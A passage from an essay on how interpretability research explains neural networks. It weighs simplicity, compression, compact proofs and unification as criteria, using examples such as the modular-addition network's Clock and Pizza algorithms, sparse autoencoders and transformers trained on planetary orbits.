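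Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared ones that rebuilt the images equally well. Those with the fewest active features learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data, while those with the most learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes and could form part of several digits. Measuring simplicity in bits rather than active features therefore favoured strokes over memorised digits. But these autoencoders compressed the images themselves, so the result doesn't show that a network trained to read digits would use strokes.

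Description length also helps with a problem called feature splitting. As dictionaries grow, they tend to replace one feature with many narrow ones, and researchers have found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. In a simple case, two features each occur in 20% of inputs, independently. A dictionary could add a third feature for inputs that have both. This always reduces the average number of active features, here from 0.40 to 0.36, because one feature is active instead of two when both occur. But by Ayonrinde and colleagues' formulas, it raises the description length from 1.44 bits to 1.51, so the third feature isn't worth adding. If the two features occurred together in 18% of inputs, the third would cut the description length to 0.96 bits and be worth adding.

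Ayonrinde and colleagues require a description to be short and also to have features that people can understand separately and then combine. They add the second condition because nobody could keep track of every interaction between thousands of features. They therefore accept the zip-file objection and add a condition that zip files fail. A further problem, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention, is that a feature can help rebuild a layer's activity but have little effect on what the network does next.

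### Simple in which language

Description length depends on the language of the description. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how serious this is. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". For her, the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a date.

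The rule for the addition network is nine characters long only because many programming languages have a symbol for taking remainders. A language could instead have a single character that stands for a table of 12,769 random answers, and in that language the random table would be simpler than addition.

The usual reply to the objection that description length depends on the choice of language is the invariance theorem, which *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses to justify measuring explanations by Kolmogorov complexity. If two languages can both express every possible program, an interpreter written in the second can run programs from the first. The lengths of a function's shortest descriptions in the two languages therefore differ by at most a constant, c, which is the same for every function.

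The theorem is reassuring for very complex functions, where c is relatively small, but less so for the addition network. An interpreter for the language with the random table has to contain the table, so c could be around 87,000 bits. Which of two small functions is simpler can then depend entirely on the language. David Lewis, who faced this problem in the best system account, answered that the descriptions should refer only to natural properties, such as mass and charge, but there is no agreed list of natural properties for a neural network.

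### Convenience and evidence

People may prefer simple explanations of neural networks because they are useful, just as most passengers find a simplified underground railway map more useful than an accurate street plan. The map's usefulness is not evidence that the tunnels are as straight as its lines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as evidence that an explanation is true, which requires some reason to think that the truth about networks tends to be simple.

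Probability theory provides part of a reason to favour simpler hypotheses. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that Bayesian reasoning automatically favours hypotheses that make definite predictions. Suppose one hypothesis is that a network returns remainders, and another is that it contains an arbitrary table, with all 113 answers equally probable for each pair. If the network returns the remainder for ten pairs, the probability of the first hypothesis relative to the second rises by a factor of 113¹⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁰. This holds even for someone with no prior preference for simplicity.

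But this argument penalises vagueness rather than length. One particular table that gives the remainder for those ten pairs and random numbers for all the others predicted the ten answers as definitely as the rule did. Anyone who thinks this table less probable than the rule must have thought so before seeing the answers.

In physics, experience supports a prior belief in simple laws. Imagine 100 small magnets. If every group of them could interact in its own way, a theory would need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, numbers to describe the interaction strengths. Nobody could measure them all, and the theory would be little more than a lookup table of experiments. If the magnets interact only in pairs, the theory needs 4,950 numbers. If they sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, it needs about 200, and if every pair of neighbours interacts equally strongly, it needs only one. Experiments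 support restrictions like these for many physical systems.

People can state that magnets affect their neighbours, but nobody knows the corresponding restrictions for recognising cats. Even a grid of nine black or white pixels has 512 possible images, and so about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to label each image "cat" or "not a cat". Averaged over all these labellings, no learning method does better than guessing on images it wasn't trained on. The labellings people care about are a tiny, highly structured fraction of the total, so a network that generalises must have some bias that suits their structure.

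### A measured bias towards simple functions

A group led by the physicist Ard Louis measured this bias directly in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in order and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods that zip files use.

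The probability that a network with random weights computes a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows about as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the network computes simple functions about as often as complex ones. If a function were instead picked at random from all the possibilities, it would almost certainly be complex.

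Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 training answers perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

To check that the bias towards simplicity was responsible, the team weakened it by starting with larger weights, which has this effect in networks that use a particular S-shaped function for σ. When the team increased the spread of the starting weights from 1 to 8, the networks still got every training answer right but did significantly worse on the test for simple targets. Networks with either spread did badly on very complex targets. Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions remained about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. This experiment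 is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, although changing the starting weights may also have affected training in other ways.

In an article for the University of Oxford, Louis says the group found the same effect in other learning tasks. He adds that the bias is too general to explain why some architectures do better than others on particular data.

These results give some support to treating simplicity as evidence. If two functions fit everything a network has done so far, the network is more likely to be computing the simpler one. The results also make Goodman's problem less serious, because researchers can test which measures of simplicity predict what networks learn. Mingard and colleagues report that they got similar results with other complexity measures.

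However, the networks with the strong bias most often learned functions simpler than their targets, so the simplest account may be true of a network but false of the subject that network was supposed to learn. The evidence also concerns only which function a network computes, and different procedures can compute the same function. Someone relying on simplicity alone would probably not have guessed that the addition network uses rotations, because a procedure that is short in a programming language may not be easy to build out of weighted sums.

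### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, score an explanation of how a network works by what it helps people prove. They trained 151 small networks to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

The networks contain an attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each of the four numbers and passes on a weighted mixture. Gross and colleagues found that the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so the head mostly copies the largest number.

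They turn such an explanation into a guarantee in three steps:

1. They write a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a number, using the explanation to skip most of the work.
2. They prove mathematically that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to assume the worst.
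3. They run the program on a particular network. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

An explanation does well if it makes the proof short and the guarantee close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the third step. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Use of the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
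|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None; runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Divides the network into three separate paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses how attention grows with each number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It works because if a network of this kind is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the related inputs with four. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker.

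The score also depended on how closely the explanation matched the network. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. This is nearly true, and it holds more closely for some of the 151 networks than for others. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that fit the assumption more closely.

This method largely avoids the zip-file objection. A zip file of the outputs doesn't help prove anything about the network, because checking the file would require running the network on every input. A proof shorter than that check has to use some true fact about the weights. But that fact need not be illuminating, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

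A guarantee can also be weak for reasons other than a poor explanation. In one attempt, the team simplified three parts of the attention calculation separately, with a small error in each. They then assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude and made the guarantee worthless. In the actual networks the errors mostly don't build up like this, but the team had no short explanation for why, and they suspect that often none exists. So the gap between 70.2% and 99.92% reflects some mixture of missing understanding and excessive caution, and the score doesn't show how much of each.

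Gross and colleagues suggest that one could relax the worst-case requirement and consider what typically happens instead. Surprise accounting, a proposal for adding up whatever an explanation leaves unexpected, takes a similar approach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising for comparing explanations because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple, and researchers have since applied them to networks that learned group operations. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for large networks.

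### The complexity gap theorem

If explanation is compression, the most complex networks might be impossible to explain. Rao proves a theorem that seems to support this. Rao defines an explanation of the function f that a network computes as a function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. If K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a constant, g and f give different answers for at least one input.

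The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so f could not be more complex than g. It is easy to read too much into the theorem.

First, K(f) measures the complexity of the function, not of the file of weights. If the addition network gets every pair right, a nine-character program computes the same function. The theorem allows a short and perfect explanation, in Rao's sense, of any network that computes a simple function, however large the network is.

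The theorem also doesn't determine how often a simpler explanation must fail. If the network gets three of the 12,769 input pairs wrong, the rule "it returns the remainder" fails on those three, which is all the theorem requires. Most people would still call the rule a good account of what the network does.

Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions with yes-or-no answers, and his calculation supports it for explanations shorter than about 18% of the full table. Almost always, such explanations get at least a quarter of the inputs wrong, so random functions have no short and accurate description. But Rao makes the claim for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which can't be correct. For a large table, a program could store 60% of the answers and answer "no" to everything else. It would be much shorter than the table and wrong on only about 20% of inputs.

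Explanations can also be local. If a network's output changes by at most L per unit change in its input, a single number describes the output to within δ for every input within a distance δ/L of a given input. "For patients very like this one, the network predicts a risk of about 8%" can therefore be accurate even when no short description covers all patients. It reveals very little about why the network predicts that risk, but it still counts as an explanation under Rao's definition, which makes every explanation a matter of fit. The theorem limits how far people can compress a network's behaviour, but it doesn't cover explanations that describe the procedure behind the behaviour without reproducing every output.

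Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites the theorem and argues for a much stronger conclusion about large language models. If people could fully explain such a model, Cheng argues, they would have a complete set of readable rules for its behaviour. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that follows if-then rules supplied by human experts. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that people can't fully explain language models and that the part they can't explain is the valuable part.

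The history of expert systems shows only that the rules people managed to write by hand were too weak. A complete set of rules extracted from a language model would do everything the model does, so it would be stronger than any expert system people have built. Even if no complete set of readable rules exists, some of what makes the model valuable may still be explainable. Adding correctly is the only valuable thing the addition network does, and researchers have explained a good deal of how it adds.

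## Unification: one account for many behaviours

Some philosophers think an account explains by unifying, which means accounting for many phenomena with few principles or patterns of argument. The standard example is Newton's laws, which cover both cannonballs and planets. Similarly, the short rule that the addition network returns remainders covers 12,769 answers that someone could otherwise treat as separate facts.

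### Fewer brute facts

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of brute facts, the independent facts we have to accept without any further reason. Physicists once had separate laws for how a gas responds to pressure and how quickly it escapes through a small hole. They could derive both once they treated gases as collections of molecules that obey Newton's laws. They may not know why molecules obey those laws, but they have less left to explain. On Friedman's view, exchanging unexplained regularities for unexplainable desires, which Oppy complains about, is worthwhile if it leaves us with fewer brute facts.

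The difficulty is how to count facts, because someone could join all 12,769 of the network's answers with "and" and call the result a single fact. Hempel and Oppenheim had already noticed that the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law entails Kepler's laws without explaining them. Friedman tried to exclude such cases by counting only statements that can't be split into parts that people could have separate grounds for accepting. Philip Kitcher replied in 1976 that this also excluded many good explanations that combine several laws.

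Kitcher's own account, from 1981, counts patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with letters in place of some of its terms, along with instructions for filling them in. In simplified form, a pattern for the addition network might be:

1. The network turns a into a rotation through a/113 of a full turn, and b into a rotation through b/113.
2. It combines the two rotations.
3. It gives the highest score to the number c whose own rotation ends in the same place.
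4. So the network answers c.

Under the instructions, a and b must be whole numbers from 0 to 112. Putting in 110 and 5 gives 2, and the same four lines give every other answer. Kitcher holds that we should accept an argument as an explanation if it belongs to the best set of patterns, which is the set that yields the most conclusions from the fewest and most stringent patterns. A stringent pattern tightly limits what can replace the letters and what form the argument can take.

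### Empty patterns and backward explanations

Kitcher needed stringency because some patterns unify too easily. The pattern "God wants p to be true, and whatever God wants is true, so p is true" yields every fact. Kitcher called this spurious unification. Nothing in the pattern restricts p, so it would yield the opposite conclusion just as easily.

If a network contained a lookup table, a similar pattern would account for its answers: "The entry for a and b is c, and the network outputs the entry, so it answers c." This pattern covers all 12,769 answers, but it would fit any other answers equally well, so by Kitcher's standard it hardly unifies them. Unlike the pattern about God, though, it refers to something researchers can find and change. If they changed the entry for "110, 5" from 2 to 77, the network would answer 77. The entry therefore explains the answer causally without unifying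 it with other answers, which is a reason to doubt that explanation is only unification.

Freeborn reports that Prasetya argued in 2022 that neural networks resist explanation on Kitcher's account, because each one needs its own enormously complex derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that an account can explain without being as unifying as Newtonian mechanics. Strictly speaking, their reply changes Kitcher's account, since he counted only arguments from the best set as explanations. But Prasetya's claim is also too broad. All networks share one pattern: multiply by the weights, add, apply σ and repeat. This pattern rules out very little until the weights are supplied, because they can be almost anything. For a network that has learned rotations, however, four lines are enough. Freeborn likewise thinks that Prasetya is right about typical networks but not about all of them.

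Kitcher also had to explain why we can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow but can't explain the height that way. He replied that we already have a general pattern for explaining a thing's size, in which we describe how it came to be that size. This pattern covers flagpoles whether or not they cast shadows. Adding another that works only for objects with shadows would give us no new conclusions, so the best set of patterns leaves it out.

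This reply works only if the backward pattern covers less. In 1992 Eric Barnes pointed out that in Newtonian mechanics it can cover just as much. Astronomers can calculate where Mars was last year from its position and velocity next year, just as they can calculate forwards. Yet hardly anyone thinks that the later positions explain the earlier ones. Kitcher could not simply answer that causes come first, because he held that claims about causes depend on claims about explanation. For a network, experiments can show which way the causation runs. Changing the input from 110 to 111 changes the answer, while overwriting the answer on the screen leaves the input as it was. But then we are choosing the explanation by causal experiment rather than by unification.

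Ioannis Votsis offers another way to exclude mere conjunctions. On his 2015 account, as Freeborn describes it, a hypothesis is unified if evidence for one of its parts also supports the others. A hypothesis without such connections is "monstrous". The conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law is monstrous because measurements of a gas's pressure are not evidence about the orbit of Mars. Freeborn applies the idea to the addition network. Early in training, its success on one pair is little reason to expect success on a withheld pair. Once it has learned to add, one procedure produces all the answers, so evidence that the procedure works for one pair is also evidence that it works for the others.

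But whether one fact supports another depends partly on what people already believe. Someone who suspects that a simple rule produced a list of remainders will treat the first few hundred as evidence about the rest, even if they all came from a lookup table. Votsis's test can therefore show that a person's hypothesis about a network is unified when the network's workings are not.

### A formula for co-explanation

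Ayonrinde and Jaburi use probabilities to measure how well an explanation connects observations. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, they define its co-explanation as

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of making all the observations together if E is true. The bottom is what that probability would be if the observations were independent. Suppose two lamps are on and, according to E, one switch controls both and is as likely to be up as down. Each lamp then has a probability of 1/2 of being on, and so does the pair. If the lamps were independent, the probability that both are on would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is 1 bit, using base-2 logarithms. An explanation with two separate switches would give 0 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define unification the same way, but average over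 the data one might observe.

The formula can distinguish a table from a rule whose details are partly unknown. Suppose that, under E, a network adds its inputs and a fixed number s, modulo 113, and every value of s is equally probable. Each answer on its own has a probability of 1/113, but the first answer reveals s, which determines the others. For ten answers, the co-explanation is therefore nine times log₂(113), or about 61 bits. If the network instead contains an arbitrary table under E, the answers are independent and the co-explanation is 0.

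However, the plain rule "this network returns the remainder" also scores 0, because it gives every answer a probability of 1 and leaves no uncertainty for one answer to reduce. It seems odd to say that this rule unifies the answers less than a version with an unknown s does, so the score makes sense only as part of a larger total. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, that total is the logarithm of an explanation's accuracy, which is the sum of its co-explanation and a term for how well it predicts each observation separately. The plain rule gets the best possible total.

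A high score can also be a bad sign. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo, who found that conspiracy theories are abnormally co-explanatory, because they connect many unrelated facts to one hidden plot. This is close to Kitcher's problem of spurious unification, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to argue that an explanation also has to be simple.

### Grades for current methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade four interpretability methods as good, moderate or poor on several virtues. They grade sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and clustering (sorting a network's inputs or internal activity into groups) as poor on both unification and the use of general laws. They grade compact proofs as moderate on the use of general laws.

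Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that researchers mostly study circuits one at a time. If two related tasks use some of the same parts of a network, an explanation that covers both gets no extra credit under the usual standards for a good circuit. There are also few general laws about which circuits to expect in a network. Sparse autoencoders connect observations to some extent, because one dictionary of features has to account for all of a layer's activity. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether counting and sorting a network's features is very different from naming every species of beetle in a forest without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. The list of every weight also does poorly on unification, since it treats each input separately.

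Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned these grades by their own judgement, using a rubric they wrote themselves, and did not calculate them from their formula. The grades also concern what a method rewards, so a method with a poor grade can still produce a unifying explanation. Nanda and colleagues found the rotations by analysing a single network, and the rotations account for its answers to thousands of pairs.

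If the grades are fair, researchers may not have looked hard enough for shared mechanisms, or networks may contain few of them.

### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis favours the second reason. It concerns how well networks understand their subjects, which is distinct from but related to how well people understand networks. If a network applies one procedure to many inputs, a person can describe it once, but an accurate description of a patchwork of procedures has to cover each one.

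According to the hypothesis, networks often track real regularities, but usually in pieces that don't add up to a small set of reusable principles. Some pieces depend on cues that are reliable only in the training data, like the snow in the photos of wolves. The quantities inside the network may not match the natural variables of its subject, and a single group of units may mix several factors.

Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because a network flexible enough to learn a general rule can also learn many separate shortcuts. Because gradient descent moves in small steps, it may find the shortcuts first, and once the loss is low, training does little to replace them. The addition network was different because its task had a simple rule and its training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Freeborn reports that without this penalty, such a network goes on memorising indefinitely.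 Language models may be more typical. He cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together produce the answer.

Most of Freeborn's own experiments show networks that learned something general, so his evidence for patchworks comes mainly from other people's work. His argument that networks can be fragile because their functions consist of flat pieces is also weak. He suggests that a small change may push an input across the boundary between two pieces, but the pieces join without gaps, so crossing a boundary changes the slope of the output without making it jump. The addition network uses the same function σ that produces flat pieces, and it still learned a general procedure.

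### Two models of Mars

Freeborn shows how much a network's design matters by training two models on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first takes a date and returns two angles that give Mars's position in the sky. It learned to match the recorded positions and to interpolate between them, including during the periods when Mars appears to move backwards. It has no representation of an orbit, so nobody could read the orbit's shape from it without further assumptions.

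The second model has Kepler's geometry built in, with Mars moving on an ellipse that has the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to Mars sweeping out equal areas in equal times. Training fits only a few numbers, such as the orbit's size, orientation and period, and fixed formulas then give the angles that an observer on Earth would see. The fitted period was 687.05 days, against a modern value of about 687. The fitted eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, was 0.096, against a modern value of 0.093.

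Most of the second result comes from the assumptions. Kepler had to discover the ellipse, the Sun's place in it and the rule for the planet's speed, while Freeborn assumed all three and used the data to find the numbers. Those numbers do include one real finding, that the orbit is not a circle, because the model could have returned an eccentricity of 0. However, the model could not have returned an egg-shaped orbit, which Kepler considered before he settled on the ellipse. An ordinary curve-fitting program with the same geometry could probably have found similar numbers without a neural network.

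Freeborn acknowledges that the model was choosing within a family of curves already known to be suitable. He rightly adds that Kepler didn't search every possible curve either. But Kepler did try and reject unsuitable curves, which this model never had to do. Freeborn leaves open whether a more powerful network could succeed with weaker assumptions.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network without such geometry built in. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, in which it had to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is a score on which 1 means a perfect match.)

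To find out whether the network had also learned something like Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already used masses and distances should have learned the new task quickly, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law in every sample.

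The five formulas suggest that whatever let the network predict positions was of little use for predicting forces. This counts against unification, since Newton's laws cover both. The formulas don't show that the network contained five laws of gravity, because a program that looks for a formula behind bad predictions may well return a strange one, and a different one each time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate list of numbers, random at first, so the encoding did not show which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear formula recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise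 during training to make the network robust to its own small errors.

They then varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force only with an R² of about 0.9. When it could use just two, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the dimensions. The number of positions thus determined whether the network's workings were closer to Kepler's account or to Newton's. Networks that used more positions predicted more accurately, because the extra positions reduce the effect of noise, so the better fit came with Kepler's account, which unifies less.

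Like Freeborn's ellipse, the limit of two positions is a hint from people who know the answer, though a much weaker one. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next step is roughly its last step plus a correction proportional to the force, so limiting a network to two positions favours computing something like a force. The Sun's pull also had the same strength in every simulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would have learned the role of mass. Reading a quantity from a network's activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Testing both networks on orbits unlike those in training would help to show whether the force-based one had learned a more general law.

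### One skull, two networks

A network's behaviour alone doesn't show how unified its internal workings are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Researchers can also draw each internal unit's activity as a picture to see how the network builds the skull.

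Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce the same image of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program produced variations on them over many generations. The second learned the finished skull by gradient descent. In the Picbreeder network, they found something close to what they call a unified factored representation, in which each ability has one function and separate abilities are kept apart. In the network trained by gradient descent, they found a fractured entangled representation, in which a single concept is split into redundant pieces that interfere with other concepts. Changing individual weights also varied the picture in more meaningful ways in the Picbreeder network.

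This is good evidence that identical outputs can come from networks whose internal workings are unified to very different degrees. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because a network that draws one picture is tiny and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that large models are fractured. They also suggest that gradient descent might produce less fracture if people used it to search for novelty instead of a single target, and they don't blame the method in general.

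*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a reason to expect fracture: unified representations are rare among all those that solve a given problem. But rarity alone doesn't determine what training produces. Simple functions are rare too, and Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights compute them far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. A similar bias could favour unified representations, although the experiments didn't test this.

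*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a second loss to training to push networks towards unified representations. A separate network would supply this loss, which is meant to encourage regularity. The simple, regular activity patterns in Picbreeder networks motivated the proposal, which rests on the hypothesis that such regularity is essential to a good representation. If the method worked on larger networks, researchers could compare unified and fractured networks with the same abilities and find out whether the unified ones are easier to explain.

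### Shared mechanisms

Networks reuse some mechanisms. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes whatever followed it more probable as the next word. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". The same operation works on computer code and nonsense words because it depends on repetition, not meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite 2022 work by Catherine Olsson and colleagues as evidence that language models use these heads for many tasks. Olsson's team had causal evidence that induction heads matter in small models, but mostly correlational evidence for larger ones.

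Freeborn describes research in which Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of about 2%. When they altered this activity to match a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. One internal record of the board therefore helps explain the network's predictions across a huge number of games.

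Vafa and colleagues found that such a record may not carry over to other tasks. They gave Othello networks small new tasks that depended on the board, and checked whether each network treated two lists of moves alike when both led to the same position. Their transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as one that had never been trained on Othello. Networks that scored higher also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as predicting which colour had more pieces. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. These networks seem to have learned as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

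Shared and fractured mechanisms can exist in the same network. A language model might use one induction head for both names and computer code, but do arithmetic with dozens of partial rules. To test whether two tasks share a mechanism, researchers can disable a part that one task needs and see whether the other gets worse. But the other task could also get worse because the network is entangled, as when a part that changes a person's hair colour in an image also changes the leaves in the background. Researchers would therefore also have to show that the part does the same job in both tasks.

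## Rival explanations of the same network

Researchers have to identify a network's mechanism before they can ask whether two tasks share it, and they have disagreed about the mechanisms of even very small networks. The best-studied examples are the network that adds modulo 113 and others like it. Researchers can run such a network on every possible input and already know every right answer, so their disagreement can't be due to missing data.

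### Adding with sines and cosines

The cosine and sine of an angle fix a point on a circle. Nanda and colleagues found that their network places each number on several circles. On each one, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, so going from one number to the next moves the point k/113 of a turn. The network mainly uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It adds a and b in three steps:

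1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which it has stored for each number.
2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it works out cos(w(a+b−c)) and adds up the results for the five values of k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right remainder.

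One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. For 110 and 5, the right answer, 2, scores 1 on each of the five circles, for a total of 5 if all the circles count equally. The wrong answer 10 scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14 but −0.99 on the circle with k = 35, and its total is only about 1.4.

Some of the evidence for this algorithm is how well it fits the network. The network could have stored the numbers with any of 56 frequencies (values of k), but only six were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used five of them. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

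Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They found that 433 of the 512 units closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. When they replaced those units' activity with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. The algorithm needs just ten directions in the units' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while deleting them made the network worse than random guessing. These results are much better evidence than the 95%, because they concern what the later parts of the network use.

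*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same kind of trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that learned to add numbers shown as images. The mechanism is therefore not limited to transformers.

### Memorising, then a rule

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to trace how the network changed during training. At each stage they measured its performance using only those frequencies, and its performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, removing the frequencies made little difference, because the network was memorising. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its loss on both training and test pairs stayed flat, but removing the frequencies worsened its performance on the training pairs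 more and more. The network was gradually switching to rotations for pairs it had already memorised. Its test loss then fell suddenly between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

The network had largely learned the rule before its test scores showed it. Halfway through training, after 5,000 passes, it may have answered a training pair correctly partly from memory and partly by rotation. These two explanations would not be rivals, because both mechanisms would have contributed to the score.

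*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the network as a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that no other kind of circuit matters for the loss. Nanda and colleagues made a related assumption in their measurements. They expected memorised answers to be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so that removing five would hardly affect those answers. If the network also contained a partial rule that used other frequencies, they could have mistaken it for memorisation.

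### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues described. They call the earlier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza is easiest to picture on a twelve-hour clock face, where 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and 6 and 7. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on one straight line through the centre, and each of the other sums has its own line. A network can therefore average the two points and find the line nearest the average, as if it were finding the right slice of a pizza. Unlike the Clock, it doesn't have to multiply a sine by a cosine.

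The Pizza, unlike the Clock, has trouble with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 on a clock face, for example, is the centre, where all the lines meet. No two of 59 evenly spaced numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of its answers right, and with three it got 91.4%.

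Both kinds of network can answer every pair correctly, but they score the possible answers differently. On each circle, a Clock gives the answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)). A Pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated three of the circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores on each circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The Clock formula fitted fairly well even though it was the wrong explanation, which is another reason not to rest the case for the Clock on the 95% fit in the network trained by Nanda and colleagues.

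Zhong and colleagues also measured how a small change in each input's position affected the scores. The Pizza treats its two inputs alike, so both changes should have the same effect, but in the Clock the effects generally differ. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, one network scored 0.99 and the other 0.33.

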